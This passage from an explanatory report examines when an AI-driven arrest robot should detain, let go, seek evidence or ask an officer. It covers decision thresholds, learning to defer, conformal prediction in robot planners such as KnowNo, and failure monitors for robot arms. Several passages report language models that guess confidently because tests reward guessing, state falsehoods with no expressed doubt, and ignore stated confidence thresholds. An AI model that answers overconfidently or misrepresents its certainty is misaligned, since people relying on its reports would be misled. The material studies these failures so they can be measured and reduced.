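Officers also make mistakes. If an officer wrongly confirms a share f of the innocent people the robot refers, and wrongly clears a share m of the wanted ones, then

expected cost of asking = r + (1 − p) × f × C_wrong + p × m × C_missed

Suppose an officer in a control room wrongly confirms 2 percent of innocent people and clears 10 percent of wanted ones when looking at daylight pictures. With pictures of a street at night, these rates rise to 30 and 20 percent. For an alert with p = 0.64, the expected loss from asking is 0.34 by day and 1.41 by night, compared with 0.64 from letting the person go. The robot should therefore ask this officer by day. At night, it should let the person go or ask somebody else, such as an officer who has met the wanted man.

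*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites several methods that train a system to abstain on the cases that human experts are more likely to get right, which researchers call learning to defer. The developer needs past cases that include the picture, the officer's answer and the person's true identity. The system learns from these where the officer tends to do better, so it may refer a case it is fairly sure about and keep one it is unsure about.

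The officer's error rates have to be measured on people the robot has flagged, because they are harder to tell from the wanted man than random strangers are. The rates may change when the officer is tired or when the robot starts sending the officer only hard cases.

### Looking again before deciding

A fourth choice is to get more evidence, for example from a second camera angle, an identity document or a fingerprint. The value of information is the expected loss from the best choice now, minus the expected loss from the best choice after seeing the new evidence. The robot should get the evidence if this value is greater than the loss from getting it.

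Take the station alert again, with p = 0.64, and an invented fingerprint check that matches 95 percent of the time for the wanted person and 1 percent of the time for anyone else. After a match, p rises to 99.4 percent and the robot detains the person. After a mismatch, p falls to 8 percent and the robot lets them go. Two mistakes remain possible:

0.36 × 0.01 × 10 + 0.64 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.036 + 0.032 = 0.068

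The check is worth about 0.13 compared with asking an infallible officer, which carries a loss of 0.2. If no officer is available, the best choice without the check is to let the person go at a loss of 0.64, so the check is worth 0.57. The check also has drawbacks, including the intrusion on someone who may be innocent. A second camera angle burdens the passer-by much less but usually gives the robot less information.

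A robot has no reason to gather evidence that can't change its decision. If p is 5 percent and looking from a second angle could at most triple the odds, p could rise only to 14 percent, and the robot would still let the person go.

When evidence comes in pieces, the robot can decide after each one whether to keep looking. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out this method, called sequential testing, in the 1940s. The robot multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each new observation and stops when they reach an upper or lower threshold. Thresholds of 98 and 20 percent correspond to odds of 49 to 1 and 1 to 4. Starting from the station's 1.8 to 1, a second view with a likelihood ratio of 6 gives 10.8 to 1, so the robot keeps looking. Another independent view with the same ratio gives 65 to 1, so the robot detains the person. If the second view had instead had a ratio of one tenth,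 the odds would have dropped to 0.18 to 1 and the robot would have stopped looking. Clear cases end quickly, which saves time over taking a fixed number of views of everyone. If further views take very little time or effort, the thresholds should be further apart.

The method fails badly if the robot treats ten frames from one camera as ten independent tests, because, as noted earlier, they tend to share the same error. If the scores of n frames follow a bell curve and every pair has correlation c, the frames are together worth

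n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent frames. Ten frames with a correlation of 0.9 are worth only 1.1, and even a thousand would be worth no more than 1.11. Suppose each frame alone has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying ten of them gives 59,049 and raises the odds at the station to about 106,000 to 1. The correct combined ratio is about 3.3, which gives odds of 6 to 1, or 86 percent. A robot that makes this mistake can reach its threshold for detaining an innocent lookalike simply by staring at him for longer.

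### Why systems guess

A system may fail to abstain because its developers rewarded it for guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such tests help explain why language models state falsehoods so confidently. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit. They also asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

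They propose stating a confidence level t in the question and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a t of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. A penalty of 10 gives a threshold of 91 percent, the same as for the arrest robot, because the two rules weigh errors in the same way.

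Developers can also set a threshold without meaning to. *TIAR* (2026) notes that if training gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. A robot trained with those rewards would learn to detain people when it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead used a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80 percent.

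Police could create the same incentive by judging patrol robots on how many wanted people they find, because a robot that flagged everybody would score very well. The Thai police used this kind of measure when they reported 14 arrests without giving the number of false alerts.

### How well current models abstain

The best language models have become much better at avoiding wrong answers. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, with no penalty for declining. When the test came out in late 2025, the highest score was 4.8 out of 100 and only three models scored above zero, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which drops the questions that had become too easy, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54. Another Google model, Gemini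 4 Argon, gave wrong answers to only 4 percent of the questions it didn't get right. Scores rose partly because the models know more. A low rate of wrong answers also doesn't prove good judgement, since the lowest rate on the earlier question set, 1 percent, belonged to a very small model that probably declined almost everything it didn't know.

Models do less well when a question lacks information and nobody warns them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with questions such as how much of a drug to give a dog of unstated weight. Larger models did hardly any better, and training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24 percent on average. Those models are now old, but the problem has persisted. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) removed the key detail from 142 factual questions, so that "Of which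 tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models asked for clarification or declined to answer 34 percent of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the complete questions. Across both versions, the models expressed no doubt in three quarters of their wrong answers.

Vision-language models have a similar weakness, which matters more for a robot with a camera. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) asked models questions about ordinary photographs, and half of the questions could not be answered from the photograph. Eight open models abstained on 11 percent of the unanswerable questions, and three closed models on 16 percent. When asked instead whether each question was answerable, the open models recognised 78 percent of the unanswerable ones and the closed models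 95 percent, but they also wrongly rejected 23 and 32 percent of the answerable ones, respectively. He and Chen then trained a small model to choose between answering and abstaining before it wrote anything else, which raised its share of correct choices from 57 to 86 percent.

A robot also has to abstain when its confidence is below the right threshold, and models are poor at following a threshold stated in words. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models still answered almost everything. When the researchers instead used the confidence each model had reported to decide when it should abstain, all ten models scored better on very hard questions. But all ten still scored below zero, which is worse than never answering, because the models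 were overconfident and applying the threshold for them doesn't correct that.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models can abstain often without following the threshold. At a threshold of 75 percent, adding an instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right.

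*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that four models' stated confidence predicted when they abstained. Kalai and colleagues published a later version of their work in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). According to Moon, the four leading models it tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent they would still have scored better by never answering.

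None of these tests involved identifying faces, and a dedicated face matcher doesn't need to follow written instructions. But if the arrest robot uses a language or vision-language model, its developer should calculate p and apply the threshold in ordinary program code outside the model. That code would still need to be calibrated on cases from the street. In Moon's tests, an outside threshold calibrated on one set of trivia questions did worse on another set, and at 75 percent it did worse than the simple instruction to answer or abstain.

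### Who sets the costs

Somebody has to decide whether a wrongful arrest is ten times as bad as a missed one, and that decision is moral and political, not mathematical. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the harm from each kind of error is usually unknown in practice. The harms and benefits also fall on different people. A wrongful arrest harms the passer-by and a correct one benefits the public, but an expected cost adds the two together as if they belonged to the same person. Someone who thinks an innocent person's liberty should never be traded for other benefits will reject the sum whatever the numbers are.

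Any threshold for detaining people implies a judgment about how much worse a wrongful arrest is than a missed one, so a police force can't avoid that judgment by skipping the calculation. Detaining people at 80 percent means treating a wrongful arrest as only four times as bad as a missed one, since 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The formula may be most useful for working backwards from a proposed threshold to the ratio it implies, so that people can object to it. It can also be combined with a fixed limit, such as never detaining anyone below 98 percent, however dangerous the wanted person is. But the objection is right that a calculated threshold can look more scientific than it is. The manufacturer should not choose the ratio, and whoever does should publish it. The law also sets its own minimum for an arrest.

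### The harm done by waiting

Asking can also hurt people, because a dangerous man may leave while the robot waits for an answer. If a dangerous man has a 30 percent chance of leaving, the expected harm from asking rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.3p, where p is the probability that the man is dangerous. The robot should then detain him when p is above 95 percent instead of 98, so in the case with the 4 percent chance of error it should detain him without asking. A slow control room leads to more detentions on weaker evidence, and police could prevent some of them by answering faster.

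The checks also burden innocent people. The station robot raised about five false alerts a day. At 0.2 each, ten days of these checks count as much as one wrongful arrest, and over a year the robot would delay about 1,800 innocent people. A gentler way to abstain would be to keep the person in view, without stopping them, while an officer looks at the pictures. This is still surveillance of someone who is probably innocent, but it burdens them less than being held beside the robot for a quarter of an hour.

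### Unequal effects on groups

Abstention can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. Jones and colleagues tested abstention on five image and text datasets in which a classifier could learn a misleading shortcut. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a network trained on chest X-rays may learn to detect the tube and miss untreated patients. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the systems abstained more often.

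The group with the lowest accuracy gained much less from abstention. On a collection of sentence pairs, abstaining on half of all cases raised that group's accuracy from 65 to 75 percent and the next-lowest group's from 77 to 95 percent, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. When the task was to judge hair colour from photographs of celebrities, the lowest group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more. The system's confident answers about that group were wrong more often than its hesitant ones, so abstaining removed the answers that were more likely to be right.

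An arrest robot with this fault would be most dangerous to the people it misidentifies with high confidence, and raising the threshold would not protect them. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the classifier to be about equally accurate for all of them. Training it this way requires knowing which group each person in the training pictures belongs to. Testers would also have to check results by subgroup, which existing tests that give credit for abstention do not do, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026).

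The robot might also be unsure about one group more often than another. Suppose it asks about 10 percent of alerts for one group and 40 percent for another, because its camera handles some faces badly in poor light. If false alerts are equally common in both groups, innocent people in the second group will wait for an officer four times as often. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) describes a way to adjust an existing classifier so that it meets set limits on both abstention and differences between groups. But if police forced the robot to ask about only 10 percent of alerts in each group, it would have to decide another 30 percent of the second group's alerts itself, despite being unsure about them. A better camera would reduce the waiting without that risk.

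## Robots that ask for help, and what their guarantees cover

The decision rules in the previous section work only if the robot's probabilities are accurate. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that lets a robot decide when to ask for help even if its probabilities are inaccurate. A developer uses past cases with known answers to find out how low the right answer tends to score. The robot then keeps every answer that scores high enough to be plausible. If only one answer is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person.

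### How KnowNo decides when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

KnowNo gives the language model a written description of the scene and asks for four different next steps, labelled A to D. It adds a fifth option, E, for anything not listed. It then asks the model which option is right and reads off the probability of each letter. It uses letters because a language model's probability for a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length, which would make long and short plans hard to compare.

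To find the cutoff, the developer collects calibration cases, which are scenes where a person has marked the right option. Each case gets a nonconformity score, equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. A high score means the model thought the right answer unlikely. With N calibration cases and a permitted error level ε, the cutoff q is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

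For a new scene, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the permitted error level is 10 percent. Then k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the developer takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, every option with a probability of at least 0.3 stays in the set.

| Invented instruction | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Other three options | Prediction set | Robot's response |
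|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.08 in total | Plastic bowl | Acts |
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.11 in total | Both bowls | Asks which |
| "Deal with that" | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.53 in total, none above 0.2 | Empty | Asks for help |

If the new scene comes from the same source as the 99 calibration scenes, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. So it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right option stays in the set. This is true even if the model is poor. A poor model gives the right options low probabilities, which lowers the probability an option needs to stay in the set, so the robot asks more often.

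Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced their main model, Google's PaLM-2L, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E whatever they stood for. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo still found the right plan 87 percent of the time, against a target of 85 percent. But it asked for help in 86 percent of scenes, compared with 67 percent with PaLM-2L.

The guaranteed 90 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With only 99 cases, the true figure for any one set will usually be between 83 and 95 percent. KnowNo's developers allowed for this variation by using 400 cases and a slightly stricter error level, to be 99 percent confident that their set met the target. Labelling the cases took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for longer tasks.

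### KnowNo's experiments

In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. The instructions were vague about the object ("receptacle" for a bowl), the number ("a few blocks") or the place ("next to the green bowl", when the person had one side in mind). The team compared KnowNo with five other methods over 200 trials each:

- Simple Set added options, from the most probable down, until their probabilities reached the target.
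- Ensemble Set did the same, but measured how often the model chose each option across 20 prompts with different examples.
- Prompt Set asked the model to write out the prediction set itself.
- Binary asked the model whether it was certain.
- No Help always carried out the most probable option.

KnowNo came closest overall to the 85 percent target. Prompt Set, Binary and No Help did not let the user set a target. When instructions were most ambiguous, KnowNo needed up to 24 percent less help than Simple Set for the same success rate. Ensemble Set did well at some levels, but it took 20 times as much computation and sometimes gave the right option a probability of zero.

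The team then used real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, though it had information about only some of them. Another picked up objects in an office kitchen and put them in drawers or bins. The researchers adjusted Simple Set to choose the right plan about as often as KnowNo.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
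| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No Help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No Help | 62% | 51% | Never |

Asking for help nearly doubled the robot's success rate in food sorting, but it asked at least once in 92 percent of trials.

The kitchen robot met its 85 percent target for plans but completed only 76 percent of its tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot can carry out the plan and that the written description of the scene is correct. If the camera software described the metal bowl as plastic, KnowNo could confidently choose the wrong bowl. For an arrest robot that planned this way, a guarantee about choosing between "detain", "call an officer" and "let go" would be of little use if the face matcher had already misidentified a stranger as the wanted man.

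### Guarantees for several steps in a row

A 95 percent guarantee for each step is much weaker over a whole task. If errors at different steps were independent, a ten-step task would go right only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). But what the robot sees at each step depends on what it has already done, so the steps can't serve as separate calibration cases.

KnowNo instead treats each complete task as one case and scores it by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step. If those probabilities were 0.8, 0.35 and 0.6 over three steps, the task's score is 0.35. The developer finds the cutoff from these scores as before. If the lowest probability in a new task clears the cutoff, the others do too, so the robot can apply the same cutoff at each step without knowing what comes later. As long as the right option is in every set and the helper picks it, the robot stays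 on the correct path that the calibration tasks followed.

Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) developed a similar method, ENCP, for software agents that follow written directions through scanned buildings. They tried it on four navigation models. When they calibrated on individual steps, the prediction sets contained the right move less often than the target rate in most settings. Two of the models were so confident that, under two of the three scoring rules and with a permitted error of 30 percent, the sets always held only the model's first choice, and an agent using them would never have asked for help. ENCP instead takes one score from each route, again from the worst step, and includes more options at steps where the model is less confident.

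### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The ranking argument fails if the new case is of a different kind from the calibration cases. Feliren and colleagues split similar routes at random into calibration and test routes 300 times. The share of test routes where the set included the right move at every step was on average within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When they calibrated in some buildings and tested in others, that share fell below the target. The share of individual steps where the set included the right move still met the target, but this is a weaker result because one missed turn is enough to get lost.

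An arrest robot calibrated in June would encounter different clothing, light and crowds in December. People, unlike objects, can also react to the robot, so a wanted man who learns how it works may put on a mask or change his walk. The calibration cases could also be unrepresentative from the start, because each one requires the person's true identity. Police would mostly learn the identities of people they had stopped, so people the robot had wrongly let go would be missing.

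The guarantee also depends on the person who answers the robot's questions. KnowNo's developers assumed that this person always chose the right option when it was in the set. If an arrest robot with a 95 percent guarantee asks an officer for help in 60 percent of cases, and the officer answers one in ten of those questions wrongly, the success rate could fall to 89 percent.

### What an average can hide

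A 95 percent guarantee limits the total number of errors but not how they are distributed. If a robot assesses 1,000 alerts, 900 by day and 100 at night, and the right answer is missing from 50 prediction sets, all 50 could be for night alerts.

| Street scene | Alerts | Right answer missing | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 8 | 0.9% |
| Night | 100 | 42 | 42% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

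The robot has met its guarantee, even though it is wrong about nearly half the people it assesses at night. The arithmetic would be the same if the 100 alerts were all for members of one ethnic group.

The errors can also be concentrated in the cases the robot decides alone. Suppose it finds a single answer for 200 of the 1,000 alerts and asks about the other 800. If all 50 errors are among the 200, a quarter of the decisions it makes without help are wrong, and the 95 percent guarantee still holds. The police would therefore have to separately measure the error rate among the decisions the robot makes alone, which is called the selective risk.

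The choice of calibration cases also matters. If the developer calibrated on everyone who walks through the station, a robot that always answered "not wanted" would be right for 50,000 of 50,010 people, or 99.98 percent. It would meet a 95 percent guarantee without finding anyone who is wanted. Calibrating on alerts avoids this.

### Calibration by group and for changing conditions

One remedy is to calibrate a separate cutoff for each group, so that the 95 percent guarantee applies to night alerts as well as day alerts, and to women as well as men. A group that the model handles badly then gets larger prediction sets, which reduce errors but lead to more questions and more waiting.

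Each group also needs enough calibration cases. If there are too few, k in the formula is larger than N, so there is no usable cutoff, every option stays in the set, and the robot always asks.

| Permitted error | Fewest calibration cases per group |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

Suppose police wanted a 1 percent error level for every combination of three ethnic groups, two sexes, and day or night. They would need at least 1,188 alerts with confirmed identities, 99 for each of the 12 combinations. At 14 alerts a day, the station robot would take nearly three months to collect them even if they were spread evenly, and the cutoff for each group would then depend on its single worst case. Smaller groups would take longer. The groups can't be narrowed to one person, because a group with one member has no past cases to learn from, so a man with an unusual scar would get a guarantee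 only about people broadly like him.

Feliren and colleagues point to two kinds of method for handling changing conditions. One gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new setting. If night scenes make up 10 percent of the calibration cases but 50 percent of the robot's work, each night case counts five times and each day case about 0.56 times. This requires knowing how the mix has changed, and it can't help with snow if no calibration case included snow. The other kind calculates how far the guarantee could fall when conditions differ. Reporting that lower guarantee is more honest than repeating the original figure, but it is useful only if the difference in conditions is small.

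A developer can also recalibrate with fresh cases from the new setting. This restores the guarantee for later cases of the same kind, but the robot has to work without a valid guarantee while the developer collects those fresh cases.

### Robots that produce movements instead of plans

KnowNo chooses among a few written plans and leaves the movement to other software. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement, so it has no short list of options to show a person. Its mistakes may also build up, as when a gripper drifts a little further from a cup at each step.

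Some of these models produce movements as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces text, and assign each possible token a probability. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) used these probabilities to decide when a robot needs help. For each token, they calculate four measures of uncertainty, including how evenly the probability is spread over the possible tokens and how improbable the chosen token was. A small second network takes the whole series of measures as input and determines whether the robot should move or ask for help.

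The team trained the network on runs in which a robot arm in a toy kitchen tried to lift vegetables and put a pot in a sink. In one version, an expert marked every step at which the robot's planned movement would not advance the task. Another version needed less labeling because the labels recorded only whether each run had succeeded. The researchers compared both versions with conformal cutoffs on simple averages of the token probabilities. They set these cutoffs to miss at most 20 percent of the steps where the robot needed help.

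| Conditions | Method | Needed help, and asked | Requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | INSIGHT, every step marked | 78% | 80% |
| Familiar | Conformal cutoff | 82% | 32% |
| New positions and objects | INSIGHT, every step marked | 43% | 73% |
| New positions and objects | Conformal cutoff | 75% | 45% |

In familiar conditions, the conformal cutoff missed 18 percent of the steps that needed help, which was within its guaranteed limit. But two thirds of its requests for help were unnecessary. The guarantee limited only misses, and a robot can avoid those by asking at every step. After the objects and positions changed, the cutoff missed 25 percent, which exceeded the limit.

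INSIGHT asked for help more sensibly but had no guarantee, and in new conditions it missed more than half the steps where the robot needed help. This is a serious weakness, because a warning system matters most in unfamiliar conditions. The cheaper version caught only 19 percent of those steps in familiar conditions and 10 percent in new ones, but it interrupted fewer successful runs, about one in eight instead of seven in ten. These figures depend on an expert's judgement of when the robot needed help, which Karli and colleagues acknowledge is subjective.

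Results were better on simulated tasks. A version trained on all the real-world runs, with every step marked, correctly classified 82 percent of simulated runs as successes or failures. A version trained in the simulator correctly classified 94 percent.

### Estimating success from internal features

Many newer models generate movements without producing tokens. A flow-matching model, for example, starts with random numbers and refines them into a smooth path for the arm. INSIGHT doesn't work with such a model because the model gives no probability for each possible movement.

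Token probabilities can also reflect uncertainty that doesn't matter to the task. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, describe a robot that learned from people who opened and closed its gripper at random while it was empty. The model would be very unsure about the gripper at those moments, even though the gripper's position has no effect on the task.

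*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the chance of success from the numbers inside the model. At each step, the system takes a summary of what the model has extracted from the image and the instruction, along with the position of the arm and gripper, and measures how closely these resemble what occurred in successful demonstrations.

To make this measurement, the developer gives every step of every successful demonstration a random list of +1s and −1s, like a series of coin flips, and trains a small network to predict the list from the step's features. Because the lists are random, the network's best prediction for a situation that occurs n times is the average of its n lists. If a situation occurs once, the network can reproduce its list exactly, and the average squared value of the prediction is 1. If it occurs 100 times, the +1s and −1s nearly cancel out, and the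 average squared value is about 0.01. In general, this value is about 1 ÷ n, so a large value means that the situation was rare in the demonstrations.

The network also accounts for how far the task has progressed, because an open gripper is normal before the robot picks something up and a bad sign afterwards. VLAConf combines the scores so far and converts them into a probability of success with Platt scaling, the two-number correction described earlier. Only this last stage needs examples of failed runs.

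In simulated household tasks with the flow-matching model π0.5, VLAConf had a Brier score of 0.068, better than the 0.094 of a program that always reported the average success rate. Given one failed run and one successful run, VLAConf gave the failed run lower confidence 88 percent of the time. The constant program did no better than chance at this, but it was well calibrated, like the robot that reported 64 percent for every alert. Its expected calibration error was 0.017, compared with 0.062 for VLAConf.

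Huang and colleagues also tested whether these estimates could identify which runs needed help. In 300 simulated runs, the robot succeeded 88.7 percent of the time without help. When an expert controller briefly took over in the 10 percent of runs rated riskiest by VLAConf, success rose to 94.7 percent, compared with 89.7 percent when it helped in a random 9 percent. But when VLAConf was used to choose 30 percent of runs for help, success was only 92.0 percent, while helping at a fixed time gave 94.0 percent with slightly less help. The researchers also picked the riskiest runs after seeing each run's complete record, which a robot can't do while it is working.

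The results on a real robot arm were weaker. The table compares VLAConf's Brier scores with those of a hypothetical program that always reports the task's final success rate.

| Task | Successful runs | VLAConf | Always reporting the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup onto table | 48 of 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Toy duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

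The imaginary program has an advantage because it is given each success rate in advance. Even so, these scores are no evidence that VLAConf could distinguish good runs from bad ones within a task on the real arm.

### Updating the estimate during a task

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues changed how such a monitor learns. The usual method trains the estimate at every step on the final result, so if the robot drops a cup at step 40, the monitor learns that step 1 was also part of a failure. Their method, temporal-difference calibration, trains each estimate towards the next one and only the last estimate towards the result. The monitor tries to minimize

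(f₁ − f₂)² + (f₂ − f₃)² + … + (last estimate − result)²

where f₁ is the estimated chance of success at the first step and the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In training, each later estimate serves as a temporarily fixed target for the one before it. If many runs pass through the same situation at step 20 and 70 percent of them succeed, the estimate there should settle near 70 percent, and earlier estimates can learn from it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, have long used this method to predict future rewards.

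The team tested it on recordings from two real robot arms, using tasks that the monitor had not seen in training. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| What the monitor uses | WidowX arm | Franka arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average action probability, uncorrected | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Action probabilities, trained on the final result | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Action probabilities, temporal-difference training | 0.19 | 0.23 |
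| Internal features, trained on the final result | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Internal features, temporal-difference training | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The new training method improved both kinds of monitor on both arms. It also made action probabilities more useful than earlier work had suggested, which matters when customers can see a model's outputs but not its internal numbers. The improvement on the Franka arm was small in absolute terms. Half the runs in that collection had failed, so a monitor that always reported 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Given one failed and one successful run, the best of these monitors on that arm identified the failed one 68 percent of the time.

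The researchers also used conformal prediction to decide when the robot should stop early. They guarantee, at a chosen level such as 90 percent, that the monitor won't interrupt a run that would have succeeded, but not that it will stop one that would fail. For an arrest robot, the same kind of guarantee would limit how often it abandoned correct arrests but not how often it went through with wrongful ones. A "90 percent guarantee" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which mistake the figure refers to.

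### Acting, asking or learning

A robot may hesitate because it can't determine what the person wants or because it can't do the task. Asking the person a question helps only in the first case. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that distinguishes the two cases.

Before moving, the robot generates ten possible movement sequences. A second network predicts what the camera would show after each one, and a vision-language model describes each predicted result, for example that the block ends up in the right-hand hole. The model then judges which descriptions match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction uses the model's scores to select a set of options. If the set contains only one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none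 of the above", the robot asks a person to take control and correct the movement, and it learns from the correction.

The vision-language model was overconfident at first. When instructed to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", it would choose the right-hand hole if all ten movements led there, without accounting for the possibility that the speaker was left-handed. The researchers therefore had the model list the possible meanings of the instruction and their probabilities before judging the movements. Just prompting it to reason step by step worked badly, and in some tests the robot asked for clarification almost every time.

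The team calibrated the system on 80 cases and tested it on 40, half of them with ambiguous instructions. In a task where a real arm put a cup in one of two bins, letting the uncalibrated model choose the movement raised the success rate by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but only 15 for ambiguous ones. Calibration and clarifying questions added 15 more points for the ambiguous ones, or three of 20 trials. A person had to control the arm 6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent when people decided when to step in and 16 percent when disagreement within an ensemble triggered the request for help. For a harder task with a block, the figures were 5, 6 and 26 percent.

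The guarantee assumes that the predicted results and their descriptions are correct. It also stops holding when learning changes the robot's movements, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrated after each round of training. An arrest robot that kept learning on patrol would also need to be recalibrated, with newly confirmed identities each time.

*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) also generates several movements and chooses among them. It estimates how far each one could be from what an expert would do and picks the one with the lowest estimate. A separate monitor can pause the robot if the model's internal state is unlike those in normal runs. The conformal guarantee applies to a single movement drawn at random, but not automatically to the one the robot selects, because the lowest of several estimates is more likely to be too low. Lyu and colleagues limit their guarantee to conditions like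 those of the calibration cases and treat their results on new conditions and real robots as tests without a guarantee.

### From handling cups to detaining people

These studies tested robots on household objects and on routes through buildings, and none involved restraining a person. Parts of the methods would carry over well to that task. If an officer radios "stop the man in the red jacket" and the robot sees two men in red jackets, it faces the same problem as the robot with two bowls, and it should ask which man the officer means.

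The success estimates from VLAConf and similar monitors are easier to misread. They give the chance that the robot will complete its instruction. If the instruction is to hold a certain man by the arm, the monitor could report a 97 percent chance of success while the robot is holding the wrong man. Such a monitor covers only the risk that the robot will fall or lose its grip, and even that estimate depends on how the training data defines success. If the data recorded only whether the man got away, a robot that held him firmly and broke his wrist would count as successful.

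The permitted error rates are also far too high for arrests. KnowNo's main tests used target success rates of 75 or 85 percent, and the system that separates asking from learning used 85 percent. With the example costs in the previous section, the robot should detain someone without asking only if it is more than 98 percent sure. Conformal prediction can be set to that level, but the robot would then ask for help much more often, and KnowNo already asked in most kitchen tasks at 85 percent.

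Unlike cups, people may also pull away, fall or fight back when frightened, which can create situations that the calibration cases may not contain. The robot can pause beside a bowl until someone answers, but if it pauses while gripping a person's arm, it is already detaining them, so it would have to ask before making contact. Developers could study some of this with volunteers who play wanted people, lookalikes and bystanders, and resist in agreed ways. These tests would show whether the robot asks in time and how hard it grips, but volunteers who know they can stop the test may not behave like people who believe they are being arrested.

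## How robots tell people they are unsure, and what people do with it

A robot that asks for help has to express its doubt in a form people can use, and people have to respond to it sensibly, but both are difficult. People checking whether two faces match, for example, make many mistakes, and seeing a program's answer first pushes them towards that answer.

### Ways to express a doubt

The arrest robot could report a 4 percent chance of error in several ways.

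| Form | Example | What it conveys | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "4 percent chance that this is the wrong person" | The size of the doubt | Which cases the figure comes from |
| Frequency | "4 in 100 such identifications are wrong" | That the figure describes a group of cases | How closely this case resembles the others |
| Word | "Probably the wanted man" | A rough impression, quickly | The size of the doubt |
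| Colour | An amber light | What the officer should do next | The size of the doubt and the reason for it |
| List of candidates | Three faces and "none of these" | Who else it could be | How likely each answer is, unless the list has figures |
| Pause or gesture | The robot stops and lowers its arms | That the robot is holding back for now | The reason |

A supervising officer needs a number, because only a number can be compared with a threshold. The report also has to state which event the number refers to, so that the officer doesn't mistake it for a similarity score or the chance of guilt.

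A frequency makes it easier to ask which cases the figure covers, but it can still mislead. In the earlier station example, the robot falsely flagged one passer-by in 10,000, while about 36 in 100 of its alerts were wrong. The officer needs the second frequency.

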